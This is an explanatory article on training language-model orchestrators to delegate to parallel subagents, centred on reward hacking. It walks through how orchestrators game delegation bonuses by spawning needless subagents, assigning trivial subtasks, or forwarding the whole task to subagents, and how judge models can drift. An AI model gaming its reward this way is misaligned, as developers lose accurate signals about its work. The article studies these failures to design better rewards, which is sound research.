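# Reward hacking in training language models to delegate to parallel subagents

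## How an orchestrator is trained, and what counts as gaming its reward

A large language model can work through a task alone, one step after another. It can also act as an orchestrator, handing parts of the task to other running instances of a model and building the final answer from what they return. Each of those instances is a subagent. The orchestrator spawns a subagent by sending it instructions, and the subagent works on one subtask in its own context, the stretch of text a model can draw on at one time. Developers like this arrangement because a large task can overflow a single context, and because independent pieces can run at the same time. Some groups of agents are very large. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that hires and manages copies of itself, reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final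 proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.

For a long time, developers built orchestration from prompts and hand-written workflows around a finished model. They now also train models to orchestrate by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Choosing what to score is hard. If developers reward only a good final answer, the model may never delegate. They can also reward delegation, finished subtasks or speed, but the model may then spawn unnecessary subagents, because it gets the extra reward whether or not they are needed.

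### One attempt at a table

Suppose the task is to fill in a table of 40 companies with five facts about each, 200 cells in all. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) partly on similar tasks, with target sizes of 10 to 50 rows. The orchestrator has a single tool, which only starts subagents. It can start up to ten in one turn, and it has at most ten turns.

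The orchestrator reads the task and writes, say, four sets of instructions, each naming ten companies and the five facts. Four subagents then work in parallel. Each can search and open pages for up to 20 turns, and none can see what the others are doing. The orchestrator waits for all four to report back, reviews their findings, perhaps spawns another subagent to fill cells that are still empty, and writes out the table. Xu and colleagues give their orchestrator no search tool, to keep its context uncluttered. Other developers allow one. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose orchestrator can use tools directly, so it could complete the whole table alone.

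A program then compares the result with a reference table. It might give credit only for an exact match, or score whole rows or single cells; *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, reports all of these. Scoring by cell is the most forgiving. If the orchestrator returns 180 cells and 150 are right, its precision is 150/180, its recall is 150/200, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.79. If used in training, that number would be the outcome reward, which is the reward for the quality of the final answer to the whole task. The orchestrator receives it once, at the end, and gets no reward for the steps before that. This arrangement is typical for language models, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains, and it provides a weak learning signal.

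### From a score to a changed model

One score on its own is not much use. Is 0.79 good for this particular table? The common way round the problem is to let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with each other. Chance enters into every word a model produces, so the attempts differ: in one the orchestrator splits the list four ways, in another it forgets a column. Write $r_i$ for the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ for the mean score of the group. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

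$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Suppose four attempts at a task score 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The mean is 0.60, so the advantages (each score minus the mean) are +0.20, +0.10, −0.10 and −0.20. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices from the two better attempts more probable in the same situation, and those from the two worse attempts less probable. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment. The process repeats for thousands of tasks.

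Developers use slightly different versions of this formula. Kimi Team only subtracts the mean. Xu and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$; in the example $\sigma$ is 0.158, and +0.20 becomes +1.26. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares each attempt with the mean of the *other* attempts. For the orchestrator's own score, this only multiplies every advantage by the same factor (4/3 in a group of four). Zarov and colleagues use groups of 16 for most of their tasks and drop any group in which all the scores are equal, since every advantage in it is zero.

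The advantage is calculated for a whole attempt, which may contain ten agents, so it doesn't show how much credit each agent deserves. Zarov and colleagues give every agent in the attempt the same advantage, as do Xu and colleagues. Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed, reasoning that a correct final answer does not prove that every subagent worked well. Gandhi and colleagues score each subagent on its own subtask when they can check its work.

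With a shared advantage, a subagent that looked up companies another subagent had already covered gets the same credit as the one that found the missing revenue figures. Over many attempts this credit should cancel out, because attempts with the redundant subagent score no better on average than attempts without it. The outcome reward then doesn't steadily encourage redundant subagents, but it also doesn't discourage them unless they make the answer worse.

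An outcome reward that ignores elapsed time also gives no preference to the faster of two attempts, one serial and one parallel, if they earn equal scores. Zarov and colleagues use this point to justify putting a deadline on their training runs. Developers therefore use auxiliary rewards, which are any rewards they add to the outcome reward to shape how the model does the task. A delegation bonus rewards spawning subagents or the subtasks they finish, and a speed bonus rewards parallel execution or a shorter running time. The advantage formula uses the total reward, so a hundredth of a point from a bonus has the same effect as a hundredth of a point from a better table.

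### How much time can parallel work save?

To judge a speed bonus, or an orchestrator's claim to be fast, we need two quantities from the theory of parallel computing. Both are based on a dependency graph, which records which steps must wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) describes agents' tasks with such a graph, where a step becomes ready only when all of its prerequisites are finished. The graph for the company table might look like this, with invented step counts and every step assumed to take equally long.

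| Piece of work | Steps | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: list the companies and split them | 4 | – |
| Companies 1–10 | 20 | Plan |
| Companies 11–20 | 20 | Plan |
| Companies 21–30 | 24 | Plan |
| Companies 31–40 | 36 | Plan |
| Combine the findings into one table | 6 | All four searches |

Total work is the number of steps taken by the orchestrator and all subagents combined, which is 110 in this example. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. Here it consists of the plan (4 steps), the slow search on companies 31–40 (36 steps) and the final combination (6 steps), for a total of 46. Adding subagents to the other branches can't bring the running time below 46 steps.

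The bound on speed-up follows at once. Running the same steps one at a time takes as long as the total work, $T_1$. Running them in parallel takes some time $T$, and $T$ is at least the length of the critical path, $T_\infty$. So

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_1}{T} \le \frac{T_1}{T_\infty} = \frac{110}{46} \approx 2.4.$$

Four subagents therefore make this job less than four times as fast. A 2018 MIT lecture has a graph with 18 steps of work and a critical path of 9 steps, which caps the speed-up at 2. The better-known Amdahl's law uses only the fraction of the work that must run serially (3 of the 18 steps in that graph) and gives a looser cap of 6.

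If the orchestrator divides the 100 search steps evenly, 25 to each subagent, the critical path falls to 35 steps and the cap rises to about 3.1. Adding a fifth subagent with 30 pointless steps to the original uneven split raises total work to 140 steps and the ratio to 3.0, but the critical path stays at 46 and the table arrives no sooner. Work off the critical path has little or no effect on delay, so *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concentrates its delay penalty on steps on or near the path.

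The formula compares a parallel run with the *same* steps run serially, but a single agent would often need fewer steps because it has no instructions to write and no reports to merge. Gandhi and colleagues compared the steps and time that delegating and single agents needed on tasks both could solve. On hard tasks in a crafting game with long recipes, the delegating agents took 694 steps and the single agent 252, but the delegating agents finished in 73 seconds and the single agent in 180. Most of the subagents in the game ran concurrently. On research questions where each search depends on the result of the last, only 1.6% did, and the delegating system took 233 seconds while the single agent took 13. But the delegating system answered 40% of the questions, compared with 24% for the single agent. Delegation can therefore improve answers while making them slower, so an evaluation of an orchestrator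 has to measure quality and speed separately.

### Raising the number without raising the thing

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without raising what that reward stands for. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write $r^*$ for what the developer wants and $\tilde r$ for the proxy that training uses, and define reward hacking as optimisation moving a model towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ at the expense of $r^*$. They trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it the target.

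For an orchestrator, the difference between the two definitions depends mostly on whether $r^*$ accounts for computation. Ten idle subagents may leave the table as good as before, so $r^*$ falls only if it penalizes the computation used to run them, which it probably should. The looser definition is easier to use because it doesn't require people to agree first on how much to penalize computation.

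Suppose the reward in the running example includes a bonus of 0.01 for every subagent. One attempt uses 4 subagents and scores 0.80 on the table, for a total of 0.84. Another uses 12, mixes up some of the overlapping reports, and scores 0.75, for a total of 0.87. In a group of just these two, the mean is 0.855, so the attempt with the worse table gets an advantage of +0.015 and the attempt with the better table gets −0.015. The model learns to spawn more subagents and get more cells wrong. If the two tables had been equally good, the learning signal would have come entirely from the bonus.

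### Two exploits and a dead end

Kimi Team named two of the relevant behaviours, spurious parallelism and serial collapse. Spurious parallelism is spawning many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, because spawning earns reward. In the company table example, an orchestrator might spawn thirty subagents with overlapping or nearly empty assignments. Trivial delegation is handing out pieces so easy or irrelevant that finishing them is no evidence of progress. For example, one subagent might confirm that the list has 40 entries while another puts ten names in alphabetical order. This earns reward when the bonus is for finished subtasks rather than for spawning. Gandhi and colleagues saw it in training when they rewarded the number of subtasks completed. Spurious parallelism and trivial delegation overlap in practice, and both exploit an auxiliary reward.

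Serial collapse looks like the reverse. The orchestrator settles into doing everything itself, one step after another, though delegation would help. It would be natural to file this under reward hacking too, as one more way for training to go wrong, but nothing is being exploited. The collapsed orchestrator collects no reward it has not earned, and it would collect *more* if it delegated well. Kimi Team calls it a local optimum: a strategy that beats the small variations on it that training happens to try, while a much better strategy lies further off. (One can imagine exceptions. If a developer charged heavily for every token, working alone with too little research might become a way of dodging the charge, and that would be an exploit.)

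The definition includes the condition "though delegation would help" because delegation sometimes lowers performance. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained scores 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs when it can delegate to eight agents and 23.8% when it works alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scores 41.6% with the agents and 48.3% without them. An orchestrator that declines to delegate on the command-line tasks may be right to do so and has not collapsed.

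An orchestrator can also spawn subagents needlessly when its reward includes no bonus for delegation. Xu and colleagues trained on an outcome reward based mainly on agreement with the reference answer, and they still describe a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps spawning subagents without improving the answer. They connect this failure to how the training update is computed. An attempt with many subagents contributes many more trajectories, so it dominates the training signal unless the update corrects for this. They correct for it by averaging over the agents in each attempt.

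Preventing the exploits and preventing the collapse call for opposite changes to the reward. Suppose that early in training all 16 attempts at the company table run serially. Their scores differ, but none of the differences comes from delegation, so the model learns nothing about it. The usual cure is to reward spawning, so that the occasional attempt with a few subagents stands out from its group. But spurious parallelism exploits that same reward, which remains available long after the model has learned to delegate. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, writes that such rewards help a model that never spawns subagents to start doing so, but do harm if they are still in place when training converges.

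A penalty for hiring too few subagents has the same problem as a bonus for hiring them. Zarov and colleagues give each attempt a hiring budget $b$ and subtract $w$ for every unfilled place. With $n$ hires, the penalty is $-w(b-n) = wn - wb$. For attempts with the same budget, $wb is constant, so subtracting the group mean cancels it and leaves a bonus of $w$ per hire, up to the budget.

### A working test

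Delegating to a subagent is useful if the orchestrator would still spawn that subagent after the developer removed the auxiliary reward, and if the answer would be worse or arrive later without the subagent.

Without the subagent on companies 31–40, ten rows would be missing, or another agent would have to fill them in after finishing other work, so the answer would be worse or later. The fifth subagent, with its 30 pointless steps, changes neither the table nor the 46-step critical path, and if only the bonus explains its presence, it is a clear case of reward hacking. If a subagent helps but the orchestrator spawns it only for the bonus, the bonus is working as intended, and removing it at that stage risks collapse. A useless subagent that would appear even without a bonus points to some other fault in training, like the one Xu and colleagues corrected. For serial collapse, one has to reverse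 the second question and ask whether a subagent the orchestrator did *not* spawn would have made the answer better or sooner.

Answering the second question requires comparing two runs that differ in one respect. *COLLATOR* (2026) makes this kind of comparison part of training. It changes a single field of an orchestrator's plan, scores the original and altered plans with the same reward, and credits the difference to that field. A single pair of runs can mislead, so the comparison has to be an average over many runs. For example, a subagent that double-checks revenue figures and catches an error in one table out of ten will look useless on the other nine.

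## Deciding whether to reward delegation at all

An orchestrator trained on outcome reward alone learns to delegate only if its delegating attempts score better than its serial ones. Early in training they often score worse, even on tasks where delegation would eventually score better. A developer therefore has to decide whether to add a delegation bonus, find another way to get the orchestrator past this early stage, or keep using only the outcome reward.

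### How an orchestrator stops delegating

Suppose the program in the 40-company example now gives one point for a complete and correct table and nothing otherwise. Working alone, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. When it delegates, all four subagents have to get their ten companies right, and an untrained orchestrator writes poor instructions that leave out which year's revenue to report and in which currency. If each subagent succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed in only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of attempts. With good instructions, each might succeed 95% of the time, and all four would succeed in 81% of attempts. Delegating lowers the model's average score until each subagent succeeds about 88% of the time.

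If a group of ten attempts early in training contains five serial attempts, three of which succeed, and five delegating attempts, two of which succeed, the mean score is 0.5. Each success then has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5, so the advantage averages +0.1 for serial attempts and −0.1 for delegating attempts. The update makes delegation a little less likely, and later groups contain fewer delegating attempts.

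A simplified orchestrator shows what happens next. Let it make a single choice, to spawn or not, with probability $p$ of spawning. Its delegating attempts score $s_D$ on average and its serial attempts $s_S$, so its expected score is $p\,s_D + (1-p)\,s_S$. Training adjusts the log-odds of spawning, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in the direction that raises the expected score. Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the average push on $\theta$ is proportional to

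$$p(1-p)\,(s_D - s_S).$$

The gap between the two scores determines the direction of the training update, and $p(1-p)$ scales its size. This factor is 0.25 when the orchestrator spawns subagents in 50% of its attempts and 0.0099 when it does so in 1%. If delegation later becomes the better choice, the update towards it is therefore about 25 times weaker at 1% than it would have been at 50%.

Groups are also small, and one without any delegating attempts teaches the model nothing about spawning. For a group of 16 the chance of this is $(1-p)^{16}$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.2 and 85% when $p$ is 0.01. The model meanwhile keeps getting better at working alone, so delegation has a stronger competitor to beat. (Subagents that share the orchestrator's weights improve too, which softens this effect. Kimi Team's frozen subagents don't.)

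This is serial collapse as Kimi Team uses the term. Moonshot's help page instead uses it for an orchestrator that hands everything to one subagent. Checking only whether the orchestrator spawned any subagents would miss that version.

### A model that gave up its tools

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, has 4 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems. It has up to 12 rounds per problem, and in each round it can make up to four parallel calls to plain tools, such as a Python interpreter, or to agents that run on larger models. When reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, the orchestrator stopped using tools and went back to answering in a single turn. It didn't collapse when it was first trained on examples of successful orchestration.

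Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to failed calls rather than vague instructions. A call runs only if its format is exactly right, and the untrained model seldom managed that consistently. Most attempts therefore ended in parsing or execution errors, whereas answering directly avoids most of those errors.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of outcome reward, because the reward had four parts, each worth up to one point: a correct answer, correct format, diversity and efficiency. Attempts that averaged at least 1.25 calls per round earned half of the diversity point, so the model collapsed despite a bonus for delegation. But the efficiency part gave a full point to any attempt that stayed within 12,288 tokens and 8 units of tool cost. A short direct answer easily meets both limits, so some of the collapse may have been the model taking the easiest route to that point.

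Delegation seems to have helped ParaManager, which averaged 70.5% on eight benchmarks after training on supervised examples and reinforcement learning, compared with 56.4% for its base model alone. Much of that gain could come from the larger models it can call, but the average fell to 66.5% when the researchers restricted it to serial execution. On the mathematics tasks, the serial version took longer (660 seconds against 529) even though it used fewer tokens (46,801 against 55,063).

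### When the starting model already delegates

Gandhi and colleagues reward each agent with its own score plus a delegation bonus, which is an adjustable weight, $\lambda$, times the success rate of the subagents it spawned. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each of their three benchmarks and set it to zero on two of them.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Score, single agent | Score, delegating | Time on tasks both solved, single agent | Time, delegating |
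|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, larger context | 0 | 73% | 96% | 36 s | 20 s |
| Research questions | 0 | 24% | 40% | 13 s | 233 s |
| Questions about long transcripts | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 13 s | 175 s |

Their rule is to leave the bonus out when the starting model already delegates enough. In the crafting game, where making one item means first making its ingredients, the untrained model could already solve at least a few tasks by having subagents make the ingredients. In the formula above, $p$ was not tiny and some attempts that delegated earned reward, so training had something to reinforce.

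The model also learned how much to delegate. Subagents can spawn other subagents, and successful attempts used more levels of delegation on harder recipes. The researchers capped the depth at six levels during training, but the model exceeded that on hard problems when they raised the cap for testing. Although it had trained only on medium problems, it solved 88% of the hard ones, compared with 20% for the single agent.

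On the transcripts they used a bonus to get training started. The questions ask for facts scattered through records of Dungeons & Dragons sessions at least 55,000 tokens long, and the model had a training context of 32,000 tokens. No single agent could read a whole transcript, but the single-agent baseline learned to search the text for keywords, which was quick and earned some points. An orchestrator can get stuck on a mediocre method like this too, so it may need encouragement to delegate even when the text is too long for one agent. Even with the bonus, between training steps 40 and 80 the orchestrator printed the entire transcript into its own context and ran out of room. It then returned to splitting the text among subagents. There is no matching run without the bonus, so we can't tell how much the bonus contributed.

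One variant of Gandhi and colleagues' crafting experiment comes close to testing outcome reward alone. Every agent received only the score for the whole task, and the model reached 79% success on medium problems after 100 training steps, compared with 89% when subagents also received scores for their own subtasks. The outcome reward was evidently enough for the model to learn the game fairly well, but success rates alone don't show how often it delegated.

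The same experiments show why a developer shouldn't treat every serial run as a collapse. In the crafting game, 83.9% of the calls that started subagents ran concurrently, against 1.6% on the research questions. One of those questions describes a royal adviser in Southeast Asia and asks for the release year of a film. To answer it, an agent has to work out which ruler the story concerns, find a legend about that ruler's predecessor, find the film based on the legend, and look up its year. Each step depends on the one before, so four subagents working at once would have to guess. The orchestrator was right to delegate, because delegation improved its answers, and right to do so serially. A bonus for concurrency would have pushed it towards useless parallel searches.

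### Teams that learn from the outcome alone

More support for leaving out the bonus comes from a related problem, teaching agents to communicate. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four identical agents with no leader and no assigned roles. An agent can send messages to its teammates and read theirs, or ignore them. All four receive the same reward,

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u),$$

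where $S$ is 1 if any agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds on half its allowance gets 0.875. A team that fails gets nothing, however little it spent. Messages earn no reward of their own, and they use up tokens.

In the first of two tasks, each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team has to submit all four numbers in ascending order. Jha and colleagues' trained teams succeeded on 93% of new problems. A model that learned by imitating its own successful teams reached 35%, and one in which each agent earned reward only for its own correct list reached 13%. Under individual reward, the agents learned not to share their numbers, since sending a number only helps the others.

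Useful communication got started here for the same reason that delegation dies out in a serial collapse. Early in training, about half of the teams contained an agent that never sent its number. A few teams happened to use one broadcast per agent, and they succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem. Because broadcasting helped immediately, the outcome reward made it more common, and by the end of training about 80% of teams used one broadcast per agent.

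Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial, repeats the number task with four agents, a model with 0.6 billion parameters and no bonus for messages, using about $50 of rented computing. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, success rose from 6.6% over the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% over the last five, and each team used 37.4% fewer tokens. An untrained team allowed eight tries at each problem reached 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, compared with 8,000 for the trained team.

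These are good results for a plain team reward, but they don't test whether an agent can learn when to spawn another. Every training run uses a team of four, and agents choose whether to send a message but not whether to start another agent. Jha and colleagues also tested their trained teams with up to 16 members, but they set those sizes themselves. Serial collapse also can't occur in the number task, because each agent knows only one of the numbers and so can't do the task alone.

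In the second task, four agents look for the exit of a branching maze, each in its own copy. Any of them could find it alone, but talking helps them avoid searching the same branches. Reinforcement learning from the base model improved the teams only modestly, and they did no better than four agents trained to work alone, counting a success if any of the four found the exit. After 50 updates of supervised training on demonstrations, the teams learned to divide the search, and removing their messages lowered success by 19 percentage points. Most orchestration tasks resemble the maze more than the number task, because a single agent can make a reasonable attempt, so the favourable result for outcome reward alone comes from the less relevant task.

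Zarov and colleagues train a model to decide how many agents to hire, but they use the penalty for unfilled places, which works as a bonus for filling them. Hugging Face may soon provide something closer to the missing test. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tutorial, says that later instalments will compare teams with single agents, at equal budgets, on tasks that one agent can do. That comparison would still not show whether a model can learn when to build a team.

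### Other ways to keep delegation alive

A bonus for delegating gives the orchestrator extra reward that it could exploit. Other methods can get past the early losses without adding anything to the reward.

One is a supervised warm start, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good orchestration before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues used 4,470 examples, generated by a 30-billion-parameter model working in the same framework. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, preferred runs that had recovered from a failed tool call, and kept any single tool from dominating. A warm start makes spawning both more frequent and more successful, so it affects both $p$ and $s_D$. It is the obvious remedy when malformed calls are the problem.

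A model trained by imitation picks up its teacher's habits, including delegating too much or too little. After the supervised stage alone, ParaManager averaged 63.4%, about seven points below its final score. On one set of coding problems, it scored 33.6%, down from the base model's 40.0%, before reinforcement learning raised the score to 41.5%. The supervised examples got the model to the point where it could learn from its own attempts, and they probably shouldn't be expected to do more.

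AsyncThink, a 2025 method for training an orchestrator together with its subagents, gets more variety by using random delegation structures in its warm start. A model left to write its own examples may repeat the same one or two plans, and the learner would then rarely try others. Random structures make the learner more likely to try a range of plans, and the outcome reward can then reinforce the ones that work. Many of these structures will suit their task badly, so they can teach the orchestrator which plans it can use but not when to use them.

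Developers can also choose tasks on which an agent working alone tends to fail. Kimi Team built synthetic tasks around searches across many independent sources, or around several lines of reasoning that only come together at the end. They added tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish either kind of task within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

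Suppose the company table has a limit of 60 steps, counted along the critical path. A single agent needs 4 steps to plan and 6 to write up the table. That leaves 50 steps for searches that take 100, so the agent fills in half the cells. If those cells are all correct, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. The four subagents finish in 46 steps, and their table has an F1 score of 0.80 even if they get a fifth of the cells wrong. The limit has turned $s_D - s_S$ positive without any bonus, even though the delegation is clumsy.

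Gandhi and colleagues found some evidence that such limits can be enough. In one version of the crafting game, they restricted every agent to a context of 8,000 tokens. With no delegation bonus, the delegating system solved 95% of tasks and the single agent solved 24%. Kimi Team's results can't show whether limits are enough, because the team combined its tasks with a reward for spawning. The transcripts also give reason for caution, because the context limit there stopped an agent from reading the text on its own but still let it earn points through keyword search.

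If every training task favours delegation, the orchestrator may learn to always delegate. Kimi Team write that they don't assume parallelism is an advantage, and a training set that reflects this needs tasks where a single agent does as well or better. Xu and colleagues go furthest towards requiring delegation by giving their orchestrator no search tool. It can't fall back on doing the searches itself, but it also can't learn to skip the subagents when a single search would do.

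### A procedure for the decision

The order below puts the cheapest checks first and the bonus last.

1. Find out whether delegation helps on the tasks in question. Give the starting model a sensible division of the work, written by hand, and compare it with the same model working alone on the same budget. The hand-written plan matters because an untrained orchestrator's own plans may be too poor to show what delegation could do. The answer may well be no. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a benchmark for building software, using two current models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and in only one of the four settings was the difference in score statistically significant. If delegation brings neither better answers nor a useful saving in time, there is nothing to reward.

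2. Measure how often the starting model spawns subagents when it is free to choose, and how those attempts score. If it spawns in a fifth of its attempts, 97% of groups of 16 will contain at least one delegating attempt. Provided that some of these beat the serial attempts, train on outcome reward alone. If it spawns in one attempt out of a hundred, only 15% of groups will contain one, and training will probably drift towards working alone.

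3. Where spawning is rare or unsuccessful, read the failed attempts. Malformed calls and missing instructions point to a warm start. If the calls work but the model can earn nearly as much alone, add tasks that exceed a single agent's limits, and keep some that don't.

4. Use a delegation bonus if spawning is still too rare after that, or if good examples and suitable tasks are too expensive to produce. Plan its removal from the start, because an orchestrator may collapse when the bonus goes.

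5. During training, record the spawning rate separately for each kind of task, and repeat the comparison from step 1 every so often with the current model. A falling rate on tasks where the hand-written division still wins is serial collapse. On the other tasks it may only mean that the orchestrator has learned to leave well alone.

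## Rewarding subagents and finished subtasks: inflated counts and trivial pieces

A developer who uses a delegation bonus has to choose what earns it. Rewarding every spawned subagent encourages spurious parallelism, so it seems safer to reward only the subtasks that subagents complete. Gandhi and colleagues trained models with two versions of such a bonus, and one version ruined the training run.

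### Counting successes or averaging them

Their reward for an agent working on a task $X$ is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c).$$

Here $s(X)$ is the agent's own score on the task, from 0 to 1, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks it gave to subagents. Because the formula averages the subagents' scores, the bonus can't exceed $\lambda$ however many subagents there are. An agent that spawns no subagents gets no bonus. The same formula applies at every level, so a subagent that spawns subagents can also earn a bonus for them.

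To test whether the averaging mattered, they trained another version in which the bonus was $\lambda$ times the *number* of successful subagents. Both versions trained on the crafting game for 50 steps with $\lambda = 0.4$. Under the count bonus, the orchestrator learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step grew out of control, and success at the game dropped sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable with the averaged bonus.

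The game checks exactly whether a subagent made the requested items, so the subagents that earned the bonus had done what the orchestrator asked. But the orchestrator was asking for things that didn't matter, so trivial delegation occurred even though every subtask was checked correctly.

Success probably fell because the bonus had grown larger than the reward for winning. The game's design may also have contributed, because all the agents share one inventory and a subagent that makes an unneeded item can use up ingredients the real recipe requires.

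The experiment covers one game, one small model and one value of $\lambda$. The model also didn't need the bonus, since the main crafting runs used $\lambda = 0$. The experiment therefore shows how a count bonus fails, but not how well an averaged bonus gets an orchestrator to delegate when it otherwise wouldn't.

Xu and colleagues found that large numbers of subagents can also distort training through the update itself. Gandhi and colleagues guard against this by giving each level of delegation the same total weight, however many agents it contains. Without this weighting, success on medium crafting problems fell from 89% to 75%.

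### What each bonus makes worthwhile

With a count bonus of $\lambda = 0.4$ per subtask, three trivial subtasks earn 1.2, while solving the whole task earns 1.0. An attempt that spawns three needless subagents and then fails the task therefore earns more reward than one that solves the task without subagents.

The incentive to add trivial subtasks also never goes away. Suppose four attempts complete 2, 4, 6 and 8 trivial subtasks. Their bonuses are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, with a mean of 2.0, so the attempt with eight gets an advantage of +1.2 from the bonus alone. Training makes such attempts more common. Once most attempts complete about eight, one that completes twelve again gets a positive advantage from its bonus.

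With the averaged bonus, all four attempts earn 0.4, and an attempt with twenty trivial subtasks earns no more than an attempt with one. Subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus, so the advantages depend only on how well each attempt did the task.

But one trivial subtask still earns the full 0.4. Compare it with a serious division of the task into three hard pieces, of which two succeed. That earns $0.4 \times 2/3 \approx 0.27$, about 0.13 less. In general, if a fraction $q$ of the serious subtasks succeed, the serious division earns more only when it raises the expected task score by more than

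$$\lambda(1-q).$$

If two-thirds of the serious subtasks succeed, the serious division has to raise task success by more than 13 percentage points. If only 30% succeed, it has to add 28 points. An untrained orchestrator writes poor instructions, so $q$ is likely to be lowest early in training, when the developer most wants the bonus to teach useful delegation.

Averaging also leaves a small reward for quantity. An orchestrator that fails one of three hard subtasks can add seven trivial ones, which raises its success rate from 2/3 to 9/10 and its bonus from 0.27 to 0.36. Padding can't add more than $\lambda(1-q)$, or 0.13 in this case, so the reward for quantity is limited, but a success rate still rewards the orchestrator for choosing trivial subtasks.

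The stable crafting run is consistent with this. Single ingredients are much easier to make than the whole recipe, so $q$ is high and the serious division easily earns the higher reward. The long transcripts are a harder case because, even after training with the averaged bonus, the system scored only 0.32 on average, so a full bonus of 0.4 would have been worth more than a typical answer.

### The orchestrator sets its own test

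In most reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in a test that somebody else wrote. With a bonus for finished subtasks, the orchestrator writes the subtasks itself and so decides how hard the test will be. A better checker doesn't solve this, because it can confirm that a subagent correctly counted the rows of the company table, but judging whether the count was needed requires looking at the whole task.

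According to Zhang, the main risk of rewarding agents individually is that credit collects on the subtasks that are easiest to solve. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to Gandhi and colleagues' reward. They argue that a score for solving a subtask doesn't measure whether it was the right subtask to create.

An orchestrator can also earn the bonus by handing over the whole task. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which trains models to delegate the reading of long documents, several models without this training, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, sometimes gave their subagents the exact question they had received. Under the averaged bonus, an orchestrator that forwards its task and copies out a correct answer earns 1.4, compared with 1.0 for solving the task itself. A subagent that does the same also earns 1.4.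 Because models already forward tasks without any bonus, training could reinforce this behavior from the first step.

### Who decides that a subtask is finished?

The most reliable way to compute the score $s(c)$ is with a program that checks the answer exactly, but few subtasks have one. If a developer has a reference table, a program can check whether a subagent found the right revenue figures. No program can grade the answer when the orchestrator asks which of two conflicting annual reports to trust.

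Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the transcripts and the research questions. Their instructions to it show which tricks they expected. On the transcripts, the judge must fail a subagent that relies on keyword matching instead of reading its text. On the research questions, it must fail a correct answer if the subagent passed nearly the same question on to further subagents, even with slightly different wording.

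With these instructions, a judge can catch a subagent that delegates badly, but not an orchestrator that assigns trivial questions. A subagent that answers a trivial question correctly, without spawning other subagents, has done nothing wrong, and the judge needs to see the whole task to find the orchestrator's fault. The check for trivial subtasks probably fits better in the instructions for judging the whole research task, which let the judge penalise subtasks that aren't meaningful or useful.

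Judging every subtask also takes a lot of compute. Lyu and colleagues trained a model with Gandhi and colleagues' method on TextWorld-Sync, a set of cooking tasks in which several agents act in one shared world. Training took about 148,000 calls to a judge model, which processed 634 million tokens. Zhang adds that a judge from the same model family as the orchestrator may drift along with it, until its scores no longer distinguish good work from bad.

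The subagent's own report that it has finished is the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, since a subagent that misread a web page can still confidently report success. If returning any answer counts as finishing, the orchestrator can earn the reward without even choosing easy subtasks. Zhang describes the finish-rate term in Kimi K2.5's reward as a reward for subagents that reach termination, which would be an easy condition to meet if taken literally.

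Lyu and colleagues tried to make self-assessment trustworthy. Before a subagent starts, the agent that spawned it writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The rubric then stays fixed. Once the subagent has finished, a separate run of the same model decides whether it completed the subtask ($g = 0$ or $1$) and scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The subagent's reward is

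$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is its score.

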